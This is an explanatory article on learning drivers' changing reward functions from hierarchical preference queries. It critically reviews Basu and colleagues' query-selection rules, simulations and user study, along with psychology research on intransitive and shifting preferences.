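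An experiment could test this by giving linked queries to one group and unlinked queries to another. Each person in the second group would see the same clips as someone in the first, but as separate comparisons in shuffled order, each preceded by the trajectory that the other person had chosen. If both groups gave the same answers to the second comparisons, linking would do little more than save viewing time. Basu and colleagues did not compare linked with unlinked questions. A simulation based on equation 9 couldn't answer this question, because its simulated drivers would respond to both kinds of query with the same probabilities.

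## How does the algorithm choose its next question?

A few badly chosen queries can use up a person's patience and teach the program almost nothing. To avoid this, Basu and colleagues generated 10,000 hierarchical queries at random and let the program pick from them. Each round has four steps:

1. Draw a sample of candidate reward dynamics (w, β) from the current belief, so that more probable candidates appear more often.
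2. For every query in the database, calculate the probability of each of the four possible pairs of answers under each candidate.
3. Combine these probabilities into a score for each query, and show the person the query with the best score.
4. Update the belief with the person's two answers.

With 100 candidates, step 2 takes 4 million calculations. The program chooses the whole query, including the continuations for both possible first answers, before the person answers any part of it.

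A database saves time because the program doesn't have to design new clips. For ordinary driving comparisons, Bıyık measured an average of 79 seconds per question when a program designed the trajectories. Picking ten questions at a time from a database of 500,000 took about 5 seconds per question, but the early answers in each batch could not influence the choice of later questions in that batch.

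### Sampling the candidates

Basu and colleagues draw the candidates by *Metropolis-Hastings sampling*, which starts from one candidate and repeatedly proposes a small random change. The sampler accepts every change to a more probable candidate. It accepts a change to a less probable one with a probability equal to the new candidate's probability divided by the current one's. In the long run, it visits each region in proportion to that region's probability.

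Sampling is easier with a single reward function because the belief is then *log-concave*, meaning its logarithm never curves upwards, so the belief can't have two separate peaks. With two modes, the belief is no longer log-concave. Suppose a driver is equally likely to be in either mode and holds her place once. If the reward weight on holding is −6 in one mode and 0 in the other, this answer has a probability of 0.25, whichever mode has the −6. If the weight is −3 in both modes, halfway between these two candidates, the probability is only 0.05. A sampler that takes small steps may stay on one side of such a dip for a long time, which is why Myers and colleagues ran a separate search for each sample.

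### Volume removal

Imagine the belief as a landscape in which the height at each candidate is its probability and the total volume is 1. Bayesian updating lowers each height according to how improbable the person's answers were under that candidate, which removes some volume, and then rescales the total to 1. *Volume removal* picks the query with the largest expected loss before rescaling:

maximise E[1 − P(a₁, a₂ | w, β)]

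The expectation is over both the candidates and the answers. To estimate it, let p̄(a₁, a₂) be the average probability of a pair of answers across the sampled candidates. The program expects that pair with probability p̄, and the pair would remove a volume of 1 − p̄. The expected loss is therefore

Σ p̄(1 − p̄) = 1 − Σ p̄²

where the sums run over the four pairs of answers. The program looks for the query with the smallest sum of squares, which means the one whose four pairs are closest to equally likely. This seems sensible, since there's little point in asking a question if the program can already predict the answer.

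### Why identical clips get the top score

An answer can also be unpredictable because there is nothing to choose between. If the two clips in each comparison are identical, the person picks either one half the time in any mode, so every pair of answers has a probability of 1/4. The score is

1 − 4 × (1/4)² = 3/4

No query can score higher, because four numbers that add up to 1 have the smallest sum of squares when they are equal. But this query doesn't change the program's belief. The program multiplies every height in the landscape by the same 1/4, which removes three quarters of the volume, and rescaling then restores the original heights.

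Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved this in *Asking Easy Questions* for a single comparison with any number of options. With K options the score can't exceed 1 − 1/K, and K copies of the same trajectory always reach that limit. Their proof averages the squared probabilities when it should square the averages. The limit is the same either way, but their formula would wrongly give a score of 0 to a question whose answer each candidate predicts with certainty.

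Clips that are merely similar cause nearly the same problem. In an example from the paper, a robot is learning how fast to reach for a plate, and any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally plausible. With volume removal, it asks whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, which few people could tell apart.

The rule is least useful at the start. Under a uniform belief over weights of limited length, w and −w are equally likely, so in any ordinary comparison each option has an average probability of exactly one half. All pairs of trajectories therefore tie for the top score, whether they are identical or completely different. With a limited sample of candidate weights, the averages stray further from one half when the candidates predict very different answers, so the most informative questions usually score slightly lower than the useless ones.

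Volume removal has still worked in practice. In the 2019 driving simulations, it sped up learning of one mode's weights compared with random questions. Bıyık and colleagues explain that the search for the best question often stops at a local optimum, which may be more informative than the global one. Using a database of random clips also helps, since it is unlikely to contain many identical clips.

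### Information gain

*Information gain* measures how much the answers are expected to reduce the program's uncertainty about the candidates. It uses *entropy*, H = −Σ p log₂ p, which is 0 bits if one outcome is certain and 2 bits if four outcomes are equally likely. For a hierarchical query,

information gain = H(average probabilities) − average of H(each candidate's probabilities)

The first term is the program's uncertainty about the answers. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the person's weights were known exactly. For identical clips the two terms are equal, so the gain is zero, its lowest possible value.

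The driver from the earlier examples shows how the two scores can rank queries differently. In this example, the query is the earlier one that opens with another car letting her through, and only two equally likely candidates remain. In the first, she becomes competitive after being cut off, and in the second, after being let through. The first candidate gives "yield, then hold" a probability of 0.714 and "hold, then hold" 0.024, while the second swaps these figures. Both give each of the other two pairs a probability of 0.131. The table compares this query with two that contain identical clips.

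| Query | Volume removal | Program's uncertainty | Uncertainty if weights were known | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical clips in both comparisons | 0.75 | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Identical clips in the first comparison only | 0.75 | 2 bits | 1.62 bits | 0.38 bits |
| Different clips in both comparisons | 0.69 | 1.83 bits | 1.25 bits | 0.58 bits |

Volume removal ranks the most informative query last. It also can't distinguish a query with one useful comparison from a query with none. The most informative query scores lower because its two answers are related, which makes some pairs of answers more likely than others. For the same reason, its information gain is less than twice that of the query with one useful comparison.

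### Tests with simulated and real people

Bıyık and colleagues compared the two rules on four simulated tasks, using 100 random reward functions and 500,000 possible questions for each task. Information gain learned the weights faster in all four. The table shows the average number of times the simulated people mistakenly picked the lower-reward option.

| Task | Information gain | Volume removal |
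|---|---|---|
| Abstract system with linear dynamics | 2.8 | 6.0 |
| Driving | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| Tossing an object into a basket | 3.3 | 5.6 |
| Reaching with a robot arm | 3.5 | 5.1 |

Random questions led to only slightly more mistakes than questions chosen by information gain. Volume removal therefore seems to select hard questions, which fits the ranking experiments, where volume removal did worse than random questions in one task.

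Adding an "About Equal" answer reduced the mistakes under both rules and helped volume removal learn faster, though information gain was still faster. With the settings in these simulations, people choose "About Equal" 46% of the time when the clips are identical. The three answers are therefore not equally likely, so identical clips score 0.64 instead of the maximum of 0.67.

In the user study, 15 people answered questions about the driving and tossing simulations, and 12 answered questions about a real Fetch robot. Each person got 15 questions from each rule in random order, without knowing which rule had produced them. People rated the information-gain questions as significantly easier in all three tasks. In driving and tossing, they were also significantly less likely to say they couldn't tell the options apart. After those two tasks, they compared trajectories optimised for each set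 of learned weights and significantly preferred the one from the information-gain questions.

The study is good evidence for people with one reward function. But the researchers asked participants to rank the features beforehand to encourage consistency, which would tend to suppress the changes in preference that hierarchical queries are designed to find.

### Why the program plans only one query ahead

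The best sequence of questions depends on answers the program doesn't have yet, and finding it is NP-hard, so no known method solves the problem efficiently in general. Even planning two hierarchical queries ahead would require scoring 400 million follow-up queries, because each of 10,000 first queries has four possible pairs of answers, and each pair would require scoring 10,000 follow-ups. The program is therefore *greedy*, meaning that it picks the query that looks best on its own.

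For volume removal, Sadigh and colleagues proved that choosing each question greedily never removes far less volume than the best possible sequence would. As Bıyık points out, this guarantees little about how much the program learns, since a program that showed only identical clips would also meet the guarantee.

*Asking Easy Questions* claims a similar guarantee for information gain, but Bıyık's later dissertation says that there is none. The original argument relied on a question providing less information, on average, after other questions have been answered. The guarantee would require this to hold after every possible answer, but a surprising answer can make a later question more informative. Suppose a driver always answers correctly, and there is a 90% chance that cut-ins never affect her mood, a 5% chance that only trucks cutting in do, and a 5% chance that only cars do. A question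 that reveals whether trucks affect her provides 0.29 bits on average. If an earlier answer has already shown that one of the two affects her, the same question provides 1 bit.

This example also shows a gap in the paper's *stopping rule*. The rule assigns each question a cost and ends the session when no question's information gain is at least equal to its cost. Bıyık and colleagues present a proof that this is optimal, but the proof compares stopping only with asking a fixed list of further questions. Suppose the program can ask about trucks or about cut-ins in general, and each question costs 0.47 bits. The general question has an information gain of 0.469 bits, so the rule ends the session. Asking it anyway, and following up about trucks only if cut-ins turn out to affect her, has an expected net gain of about 0.05 bits. In the simulations, the rule still stopped close to the best time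 in all four tasks.

### Information gain for hierarchical queries

Bıyık suggests in his dissertation that information gain could also select hierarchical queries. The change to the program would be small. If pᵢ(a) is the probability of a pair of answers a under candidate i, and there are M candidates, the sampled form is

information gain ≈ (1/M) Σᵢ Σₐ pᵢ(a) log₂[pᵢ(a) / p̄(a)]

The program already calculates every pᵢ(a) for volume removal, so only the final formula would be different.

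However, the second term of the information gain would then include uncertainty about the driver's mood as well as how hard the question is for her. After being cut off, she holds her place 84.5% of the time, which leaves 0.62 bits of uncertainty about one answer. If it were also known that she was competitive, only 0.28 bits would remain. More than half of the uncertainty comes from her mood, even though she would find the question easy in either mood. Information gain would therefore tend to favour opening clips that reliably put her in one mood. Those clips help the program learn what she wants in that mood, but it may have to show others to find out where her mood changes.

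Designers who mainly want to learn what causes the switching could measure the information gained about the gate weights alone, which Basu and colleagues found slow to learn, but this would take much more computation. Bıyık and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which the goal is to learn only the reward weights, but how large a difference must be for a person to notice it is also unknown. Their formula needs a separate set of reward-weight samples for each possible value of that threshold, so 100 values with 100 samples each would require 10,000 samples instead of 100. They suggest learning both unknowns together to reduce the computation, although the program then uses some of its questions to learn about the threshold, which isn't the goal.

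## What did the simulations and the user study show?

Basu and colleagues tested their method on simulated people, whose true reward weights they knew, and then on ten real people. In the simulations, the method recovered the weights for both modes when the simulated people switched between them as the model assumes. In the user study, it learned two almost identical reward functions for each participant, so the study could not show whether anyone switched modes.

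### The simulated drivers

Five features described each trajectory: speed, closeness to the road's edges, closeness to the lane centre, closeness to other cars, and how well the car's heading matched the road's. With two modes, the program had to learn five reward weights for each mode and five gate weights, 15 in total.

The researchers measured progress by the angle between the learned weights and the true ones. For each set of five weights, they calculated

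r = E[(v̂ · v*) / (‖v̂‖ ‖v*‖)]

Here v* is the list of true weights, treated as an arrow; v̂ is a candidate list drawn from the program's current belief; and the double bars give an arrow's length. The fraction is the *cosine* of the angle between the two arrows. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Because r averages this cosine over the candidates, it approaches 1 only when the program's belief is concentrated around the true direction.

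| Test | Questions | Queries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five error-free people | Random features, no driving scenes | 600 | All three sets of weights converged well |
| Five error-free people | Driving scenes, chosen by volume removal or at random | 600 | Volume removal sped up learning of mode 2's reward weights |
| Five people who make errors | Driving scenes, chosen by volume removal | 2,000 | The program learned all three sets, the gate weights slowly |
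| People who differ in how often they are in mode 1 | Driving scenes, chosen by volume removal | 600 | Mode 1's reward weights converged faster when mode 1 was more common |

The error-free people always entered the more probable mode and always picked the option with the higher reward in that mode. Their mode depended only on the last clip, so a program with the correct gate weights could have predicted it exactly. This is easier than learning from a driver whose mood is only partly predictable. But the program still interpreted the answers with the logit model, so these tests also show that it can handle people who are more consistent than that model assumes.

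In the first test, the researchers generated the features of each sub-query at random and independently of the others, so the questions did not form scenes in which each comparison continued from the one before. The program still learned the weights, as expected from the factorisation derived earlier, because simulated people answer linked and unlinked questions in the same way.

The evidence for choosing questions by volume removal is weak. The gain appeared in the weights of one mode, mode 2, averaged over five simulated people, and the paper reports no statistical test of it. Mode 2 is simply the mode with the smaller mode-utility weight on the first feature, so it isn't obvious why it should benefit. The result may be chance, or mode 2 may have been the rarer mode in these scenes and better-chosen questions may have made up for that.

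In the third test, the gate weights needed more queries than the reward weights. This is unsurprising, because an answer carries information about the gate weights only if the two modes would tend to produce different choices. The number of queries is a practical problem because a run of 2,000 hierarchical queries requires 4,000 answers and 10,000 clips, which would take about 14 hours to watch at five seconds each.

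The last test covered people who were in mode 1 between 39% and 60% of the time. Over 600 queries, they gave between about 470 and 720 answers in mode 1, so faster learning at the higher frequency is unsurprising. The researchers also intended this as a test of robustness, because the program still assumed that both modes were equally likely at the start. But with a uniform G, the starting mode has no effect on the answers. If the researchers varied the frequencies through the mode-utility weights, as their description suggests, the program's assumptions were still correct. The test also does not show how well the program learns a rare mode.

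### What the cosine leaves out

Every simulated person had two modes and followed the model's formulas, or an error-free version of them. The simulations therefore test whether the algorithm works if the model describes people correctly, but they don't test that assumption. Basu and colleagues say their main insight is that reward dynamics match human preferences more accurately than a static reward function, but none of their simulations fits a static reward function for comparison.

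The cosine makes it hard to guess how such a comparison would have come out. Two random lists of five weights are at right angles on average. A single list halfway between them would have a cosine of 0.71 with each, so r has to be well above 0.71 for both modes before it shows that the program has separated them. Similar modes are even harder to tell apart this way. In the speed and clearance example, the calm weights (1, 2) and the impatient weights (2, 1) have a cosine of 0.8. A program that gave the calm weights to both modes would score 1 for the calm mode and 0.8 for the impatient one, even though the two modes rank trajectories A and B differently.

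The cosine also ignores the length of the weight vector, which affects the choices of everyone except error-free people. The driver in the cut-in example has a gate weight of 2, and after another car cuts her off she holds her place 84.5% of the time. A program that learned her reward weights exactly but estimated the gate weight as 0.2 would have a perfect r for all three sets of weights, yet it would predict that she holds her place only 54.5% of the time.

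Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023) later raised a more general problem in *Do we use the Right Measure?* They studied how well this cosine, which they call alignment, indicates the quality of the robot's resulting behaviour. In one example, a robot plans a path for a user who cares equally about its length and smoothness, with weights (0.5, 0.5). The estimates (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4) both have a cosine of 0.98 with the true weights. In one scene, the user loses 0.08 units of reward with the first estimate and 0.52 with the second. In another, the user loses 0.17 with the first and nothing with the second.

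They also proved that for any cosine below 1, there is no limit on how much reward the robot may lose. To see how often this matters, they drew random weights for three robot tasks, one of them a version of the driving simulator that Basu and colleagues used, and correlated the cosine with the share of the best possible reward that each estimate obtained. For driving, the average correlation was 0.45, and individual cases ranged from −0.39 to 0.96. The estimates were random rather than learned, so many of them were far from the truth. The figures therefore do not directly measure how misleading a cosine of 0.95 is after hundreds of queries. Even so, a rising curve of r is not enough to conclude that the car drives better.

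In *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024), Ellis, Ghosal, Bıyık and colleagues judge a learned reward function by what it implies, such as the answers it predicts or the ranking it produces, because many different weights rank trajectories the same way. They choose questions to reduce only the uncertainty that affects those results. In their experiments, this performed up to 85% better than choosing questions by information gain when the program had to apply what it had learned in a new setting.

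### Ten people in a driving simulator

The user study tested two hypotheses. One was that the learned weights would represent how people wanted the car to drive. The other was that some people change their preferences in response to what other drivers do.

Basu and colleagues first learned a general model from 50 hierarchical queries and used it as the prior for all ten participants, so that learning would start from roughly legal driving. Each participant then answered more queries, but the paper doesn't report how many, or who answered the first 50.

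In the second part, participants rated trajectories. Each rating question opened with a demonstration, which was meant to set the person's mood as in a hierarchical query. The participant then watched five continuations, each optimised for a different set of weights:

- the learned weights for mode 1
- the learned weights for mode 2
- a perturbed version of the mode 1 weights
- a perturbed version of the mode 2 weights
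- random weights, centred on one of the two learned sets but spread much more widely

For each continuation, participants rated their agreement with "I would like to ride this car" on a seven-point scale. In several questions, the researchers kept the other car's behaviour the same and changed what the participant's own car did.

Participants rated the trajectories from the two learned sets of weights highest, and the difference was statistically significant. Trajectories from the perturbed weights came next, and those from the random weights came last. Nearly everyone wanted the car to keep its distance from others and to go fast, but their weights for keeping to the lane and staying away from the road's edge varied more.

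This is evidence that the learned weights were better than the alternatives, but those alternatives were weak. According to Bıyık, whose dissertation reports the same study, the researchers made the perturbed weights by adding random noise to each learned weight, with a standard deviation of half the length of the arrow. With five weights, this typically turns the arrow by about 45 degrees. The researchers then restricted the perturbed weights for staying on the road and avoiding collisions, which would have limited the harm to the driving. For the random weights, the standard deviation was four times as large, which typically turns the arrow by about 75 degrees. The paper mentions no such restriction for these weights, so some of their trajectories may have been bad driving.

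The second hypothesis fared worse. For each participant, the researchers compared the rewards that the two learned sets gave to an average trajectory:

(ŵ₁ · φ̄ − ŵ₂ · φ̄) / (ŵ₁ · φ̄)

Here φ̄ is the average of each feature over the trajectories in the database. The difference was between 6% and 12%. Participants sometimes rated the mode 1 trajectory higher and sometimes the mode 2 trajectory, but their preference did not depend significantly on their mode.

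The percentages are a poor measure of how different the two modes were. Suppose the average trajectory has speed 2 and clearance 2. The calm and impatient weights from the earlier example both give it a reward of 6, a difference of 0%, even though they rank some trajectories differently. Weights of (1, 2) and (0.9, 1.8) give it rewards that differ by 10%, even though they rank every pair of trajectories the same way. The weights themselves are stronger evidence, and the researchers describe them as very close.

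If both modes have the same reward weights, switching between them doesn't change a driver's answers, so the answers carry no information about the gate weights. The researchers say the gate weights had become relatively unimportant. The study therefore provides no evidence about what makes drivers switch between modes, and modeling that was the new part of the method.

Alternating ratings would not have been good evidence for switching, because someone with one reward function who likes two trajectories equally will rate each of them higher about half the time. Only a link between the preferred trajectory and the preceding events could support the hypothesis. Because the two learned sets produced such similar driving, the study had little chance of finding that link even if the participants did switch. Bıyık's dissertation repeats the 2019 paper's numbers and states more plainly that the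 results on this hypothesis are inconclusive.

### Why the two modes came out alike

Basu and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that only a small region of the space of possible reward functions produces legal driving, so any two acceptable sets of weights will be close together. The program used most of its queries to find this region and would have needed more to tell modes apart within it. They also suggest that the simulator may not have been realistic enough to make anyone angry or frustrated.

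Another experiment in Bıyık's dissertation fits the first explanation. Ten people answered 150 ordinary comparisons about driving and 150 about a robot tossing an object towards two baskets, and the program fitted one reward function to each person in each task. The driving rewards were very similar, except for those of one person who preferred hitting the other car to leaving the road and another who regarded some collisions as near misses, acceptable for the sake of speed. In the tossing task, people fell into four groups, some aiming for the near basket and some for the far one. These differences are between people rather than within one person, but they suggest that the driving task left little room for disagreement of any kind.

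But legality alone cannot explain the result, because a driver can usually either let another car in or hold her place without breaking the law. That choice motivated the method. The problem may be that none of the features measures whether the car made room for another. A change from cooperative to competitive driving could appear only indirectly, for example as more weight on speed or less on distance from other cars.

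The choice of questions could also be improved. In the method of Ellis and colleagues, designers supply test questions that represent the setting in which the robot will work, and the program selects questions mainly about differences that affect the answers to those test questions. A test set made up only of legal manoeuvres might have directed more questions at differences between acceptable styles. Ellis and colleagues have tested their method only with one reward function per person.

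Two further explanations come from the procedure. All the participants started from the same prior, and if its two modes were already close, separating them would have taken many answers. The 50 queries also gave only 100 yes-or-no answers to estimate 15 weights, whereas the simulations ran for at least 600 queries.

The other possible explanation is label switching. The researchers guarded against it by fixing the order of the modes, but that rule works poorly if the first feature has little effect on the person's mood. If the modes were then labeled differently across the sampled candidates, averaging over the candidates would make two clearly different moods look like one. The published results are not enough to distinguish this from a participant who really had a single reward function.

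### The comparisons that are missing

Nobody fitted a static reward function to the participants' answers. The two learned sets of weights were so close that a single set would probably have produced almost the same trajectories and ratings. The high ratings therefore support learning weights from comparisons, which earlier studies had already shown to work, but they are not evidence that adding a second mode helps.

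The study also didn't test whether the participants' own answers improved on the shared starting model. Trajectories optimised for that model, or for another participant's weights, would have been a useful sixth option. The earlier study of student passengers by Basu, Yang and colleagues included another participant's driving style for comparison.

*Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, of which Basu was also the first author, had already used a suitable design. Ten students answered 20 questions of each of two kinds, and the program learned one reward function from the answers to each kind. The students then chose between the two resulting trajectories in ten new driving scenes. The same procedure could compare a static reward function with reward dynamics learned from the same answers. With the reward dynamics, the car would have to predict the person's mode from the opening clip, so the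 test would also cover the gate weights.

A simpler test would have the program learn from most of a person's answers and predict the rest, once with one mode and once with two. Wilde and Alonso-Mora note that such predictive measures suit user studies because they do not require the person's true weights, although the result depends on which questions are held out. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) proposes another measure that does not require the true weights, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. It compares a person's ranking of behaviours with the ranking that a reward function implies. In the paper's study of 11 reinforcement learning practitioners, access to the measure significantly improved the participants' choice of reward function. For drivers, it could be calculated separately after clips that provoke the person and after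 clips that do not.

Bıyık also points out that assuming a known number of modes is unrealistic for one person whose preferences change. He suggests fitting models with different numbers of modes and keeping the simplest one that performs reasonably well. With modes as close as those in the user study, that rule could easily have kept just one. His approach also prevents the program from choosing its questions actively until the number of modes is fixed.

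There appears to be no published replication of the user study. Myers and colleagues, who again include Bıyık and Sadigh, ran the closest later test. They did measure predictions of held-out rankings, but they deliberately avoided assuming any rule for how people move between modes. They also created the modes themselves, so their results do not show whether the ten drivers had more than one reward function.

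## Do people switch between preferences, and how can switching be told from noise?

The study of ten drivers left this question open, but psychologists have worked on a simpler version of it since the 1960s. They ask a person the same questions many times and examine how the answers vary. The main experiments use gambles, because an experimenter can describe a gamble exactly. None involved driving or deliberate provocation, so they are evidence about how much preferences vary in calm conditions, not about what provocation does.

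### Choices that form a circle

In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) tried to produce choices that no ranking can represent. His five gambles ranged from a 7-in-24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11-in-24 chance of winning $4.00, with each step taking 25 cents off the prize and adding 1/24 to the chance. He showed each chance on a shaded disc, which made small differences hard to see. He expected some people to choose by prize between adjacent gambles and by chance of winning when the gambles were far apart.

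Tversky screened 18 Harvard undergraduates, kept the eight who tended to make circular choices between gambles, and asked them about every pair of gambles 20 times over five weekly sessions. For five of the eight, his test rejected the hypothesis that their majority choices formed a ranking. One student explained that he took the higher prize when the chances of winning were close and the better chance when they were not. The student followed this rule throughout, so his circular choices did not come from a change of mood.

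Suppose people compare two options one feature at a time and add up the advantages and disadvantages. Tversky also proved that, with three or more features, their choices are sure to be consistent only if every difference counts in exact proportion to its size, as it does when the reward is a weighted sum of features. A passenger who overlooks small differences in clearance breaks that condition even with only one mode.

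### The test that pairwise answers allow

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, object that circular majorities don't prove inconsistent preferences. They describe an academic who chooses between three meeting places, always taking the one nearest to where she teaches that day. Her ranking is consistent every day, but her majority choices form the same circle as in the earlier three-mode example.

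Their alternative test allows the ranking to change from one answer to the next. If every answer comes from some consistent ranking, then

P(a over b) + P(b over c) + P(c over a) ≤ 2

At most two of the statements "a is above b", "b is above c" and "c is above a" can be true in any one ranking. The average number of true statements across a mixture of rankings is therefore at most 2. Three values of 0.8 add up to 2.4, so no such mixture can produce them, whatever the number of modes and their shares.

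A sum below 2 is much less informative. A person with one reward function and logit errors also always stays within the limit, and two thirds of all possible combinations of three probabilities have a sum between the lower limit of 1 and the upper limit of 2. Passing the test is therefore no evidence that a person has several modes.

The test also assumes that each mode has the same share of the answers in all three comparisons. Suppose a driver ranks the options a, b, c when angry and c, b, a when calm. If a program asks her to compare a with b and b with c only when she is angry, and c with a only when she is calm, the sum is 3. A sum above 2 could therefore be a sign of switching when the questions follow different driving scenes.

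Regenwetter and colleagues reanalysed Tversky's data and found that six of the eight students exceeded the limit for at least one set of three gambles, but only one did so by more than chance could explain. He picked the $5.00 gamble over the $4.25 one 60% of the time, the $4.25 gamble over the $4.00 one every time, and the $4.00 gamble over the $5.00 one 75% of the time, for a sum of 2.35. The researchers then tested 18 unscreened students on two sets of cash gambles and one set with prizes such as film rentals. One student significantly exceeded the limit in both cash sets, and nobody did in the prize set.

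They conclude that there is little evidence of truly circular preferences, but each student answered only 20 times per pair. If the true probabilities were 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, which sum to 2.1, the excess over 2 would reach two standard errors only after about 160 answers per pair. In simulations, the researchers' test detected 77% of violations drawn at random from the full range of possibilities, but small violations are much harder to detect.

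### Hard comparisons

Even a sum reliably above 2 can come from a person who has only one ranking but makes mistakes. Birnbaum (2021), in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, describes a person who always ranks a above b and b above c. She makes a mistake 10% of the time when comparing a with b or b with c, and 30% of the time when comparing a with c. She therefore chooses a over b with probability 0.9, b over c with probability 0.9, and c over a with probability 0.3. These add up to 2.1, which no mixture of error-free rankings could produce.

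Error rates can differ because some comparisons are harder than others, even when the rewards are equally far apart. In another of Birnbaum's examples, a person can't decide between a trip to Paris and a trip to Rome. She always prefers Rome plus a dollar to Rome alone, but she picks Rome plus a dollar over Paris only half the time. The logit model can't represent this, because it requires the extra dollar to have the same effect in both comparisons.

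*Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) works out which choice probabilities could come from differing tastes, which from hard comparisons, and which only from both together. The paper is about groups of people, but the same arithmetic applies to one person if modes replace people. The table applies it to five cases.

| P(a over b) | P(b over c) | P(c over a) | Sum | Switching alone | Hard comparisons alone | Both together |
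|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.39 | 1.81 | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2.00 | Possible | Impossible | Possible |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 2.20 | Impossible | Possible | Possible |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 2.40 | Impossible | Impossible | Possible |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 2.70 | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |

"Switching alone" means that in each mode the choice depends only on the rewards of the two options. "Hard comparisons alone" means that there is one fixed ranking, and any pair can be hard to compare as long as the better option is chosen at least half the time. When both occur, the upper limit on the sum rises to 2.5.

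Three values of 0.8 therefore rule out mixtures of rankings, but not a person who switches modes and also finds some comparisons hard. Suppose she has the rankings a > b > c, b > c > a, and c > a > b, each a third of the time. In each mode she is certain about neighbouring options but picks the best over the worst only half the time. All three probabilities are then 0.83. In this example the hard pair changes with the mode, which seems unlikely if the difficulty comes from the video clips. Si shows that if the same pair is hardest in every mode, the sum of the probabilities with that pair counted twice can't exceed 3. Three values of 0.8 give 3.2, which rules out that case as well.

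The first row comes from a real experiment on snacks, where a is KitKat, b is M&M's and c is a fruit snack. A single reward function with equally easy comparisons can't produce these numbers, because KitKat should beat the fruit snack at least as often as it beats M&M's. Chocolate may be hard to compare with fruit, or some people may want chocolate and others fruit. Si tested both explanations on this experiment and another on image similarity, and differing tastes alone fitted both datasets better than hard comparisons alone. Because these tastes differ between people, the result is a reason to be careful when pooling people's answers, but it isn't evidence that any one person switches.

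### Separating change from error

Birnbaum's own experiment does concern individuals. It included 12 choices between gambles, and each participant made every choice twice in each of 30 short sessions. The method assumes that a person's true preference stays the same within a session, so a different answer to the same question in that session must be an error. If e is the probability of an error, the two answers differ with probability

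2e(1 − e)

because exactly one of them has to be wrong. This holds whichever option the person truly prefers. If the answers differ 18% of the time, e is 0.1.

Comparing answers from different sessions then shows how often the preference itself changes. Suppose a person's answers to the same question differ 18% of the time within a session but 30% of the time between sessions far apart. With a 10% error rate, these figures fit someone who truly prefers one option in about 90% of sessions and the other in the rest. The same calculation would work for an annotator who judges the same two chatbot responses several times.

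Birnbaum analysed data from 22 students after excluding two who answered almost at random. Half of the 22 gave consistent answers within sessions at least 90% of the time, which corresponds to an error rate of about 5% or less. Fourteen showed evidence that their true preferences changed during the experiment. For 21 of the 22, answers differed more often the further apart the sessions were, a trend that error alone would not produce. The trend was significant for 15 of them.

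This is the best evidence here that one person's preferences can change within a short time, since all 30 sessions took less than two hours. It is weaker evidence for modes, because a slow drift in a single set of weights would also make distant sessions less alike. Birnbaum's simulations include such a drift.

One participant gave varied answers for 21 sessions, then chose in a circle every time in the last eight. The simple rule of always taking the gamble more likely to pay the larger prize produces that circle. The change looks more like the discovery of a rule than a passing mood, although a tired person might also settle on a simple rule. The sum test misses these circular choices because averaging over all sessions gives sums between 1.5 and 1.8. Seven participants had significantly circular preferences at least part of the time, and three of them passed the sum test.

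Averages also don't show whether answers to different questions change together. Birnbaum found that 12 of the 22 people repeated whole patterns of answers more often than they would have if their choices were independent, as expected if people have lasting modes. Regenwetter and colleagues' statistical test assumes independent answers, and Birnbaum argues that their data violate this assumption too. Regenwetter and others have disputed this claim.

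Repeating questions reveals only changes that last longer than the gap between the repeats. The driver from earlier has a weight of +4 on speed in 70% of her choices and −4 in the rest. If her mode lasts for a whole session, her two answers to a repeated question differ 4% of the time, and the method correctly estimates a low error rate. If her mode can change with every question, they differ 43% of the time, and the estimate rises to 31%. This problem affects the version of reward dynamics that Basu and colleagues implemented, in which the mode can change with every comparison.

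### Rival explanations and their patterns

Besides error and difficulty, several other things can make one person's answers vary. Each tends to leave its own pattern.

| Explanation | Pattern in the answers |
|---|---|
| Lasting modes | Repeats agree when they are close together. Answers to related questions change together and later change back. |
| Random error | Repeats differ as often after a minute as after a week. A reversal on one question does not predict reversals on others. |
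| Hard comparisons | Reversals cluster on particular pairs, whatever happened before. |
| A missing feature | Answers follow something that the designers could have recorded, and become predictable once they add it. |
| Effects of the options offered | The person repeats the same answers, but they don't form a ranking, or a third option changes the choice between two others. |
| Learning | Answers change and stay changed. |
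| Fatigue | Reversals become more common late in a session and rarer after a break. |

Whether a person seems to switch between modes or to respond to a missing feature depends on what the designers measure. For example, the academic with three meeting places seems to have three modes only if nobody records where she teaches.

*Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (Masatlioglu and Vu, 2025) models a person who deliberates with probability α and then picks the best option. Otherwise, she relies on a fast, intuitive system that follows the logit model with its own weights, which may favour whatever is most noticeable. This model fitted data on choices between earlier and later rewards better than the ordinary logit model and several others.

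Mathematically, it is a mixture of two modes, so its pairwise probabilities also satisfy the sum test. But the modes don't mean the same thing as the calm and impatient driver's modes. If time pressure makes deliberation rarer, a driver in a hurry may choose differently because she is thinking less, even though she wants the same things. An experiment on impatience therefore has to vary the time limit separately from the traffic.

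### An experiment to tell them apart

A study of drivers could combine these ideas. It could use 12 comparisons between trajectories and three opening clips, in which another car cuts the driver off, lets her through, or does nothing unusual. Each comparison would appear twice after each opening clip, in random order, for 72 questions a session. If the opening clip and the two trajectories last five seconds each, a session would take 18 minutes of viewing. Four sessions on different days would give 288 answers per person, and the researchers could impose a short time limit in two randomly chosen sessions.

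Random order keeps learning and fatigue from being confused with the effect of the clips. Since every comparison follows each clip equally often, the sum test is also valid for any three trajectories that the study compares in all three pairs. Each pair gets 24 answers, enough to detect a sum of 2.4 but not 2.1.

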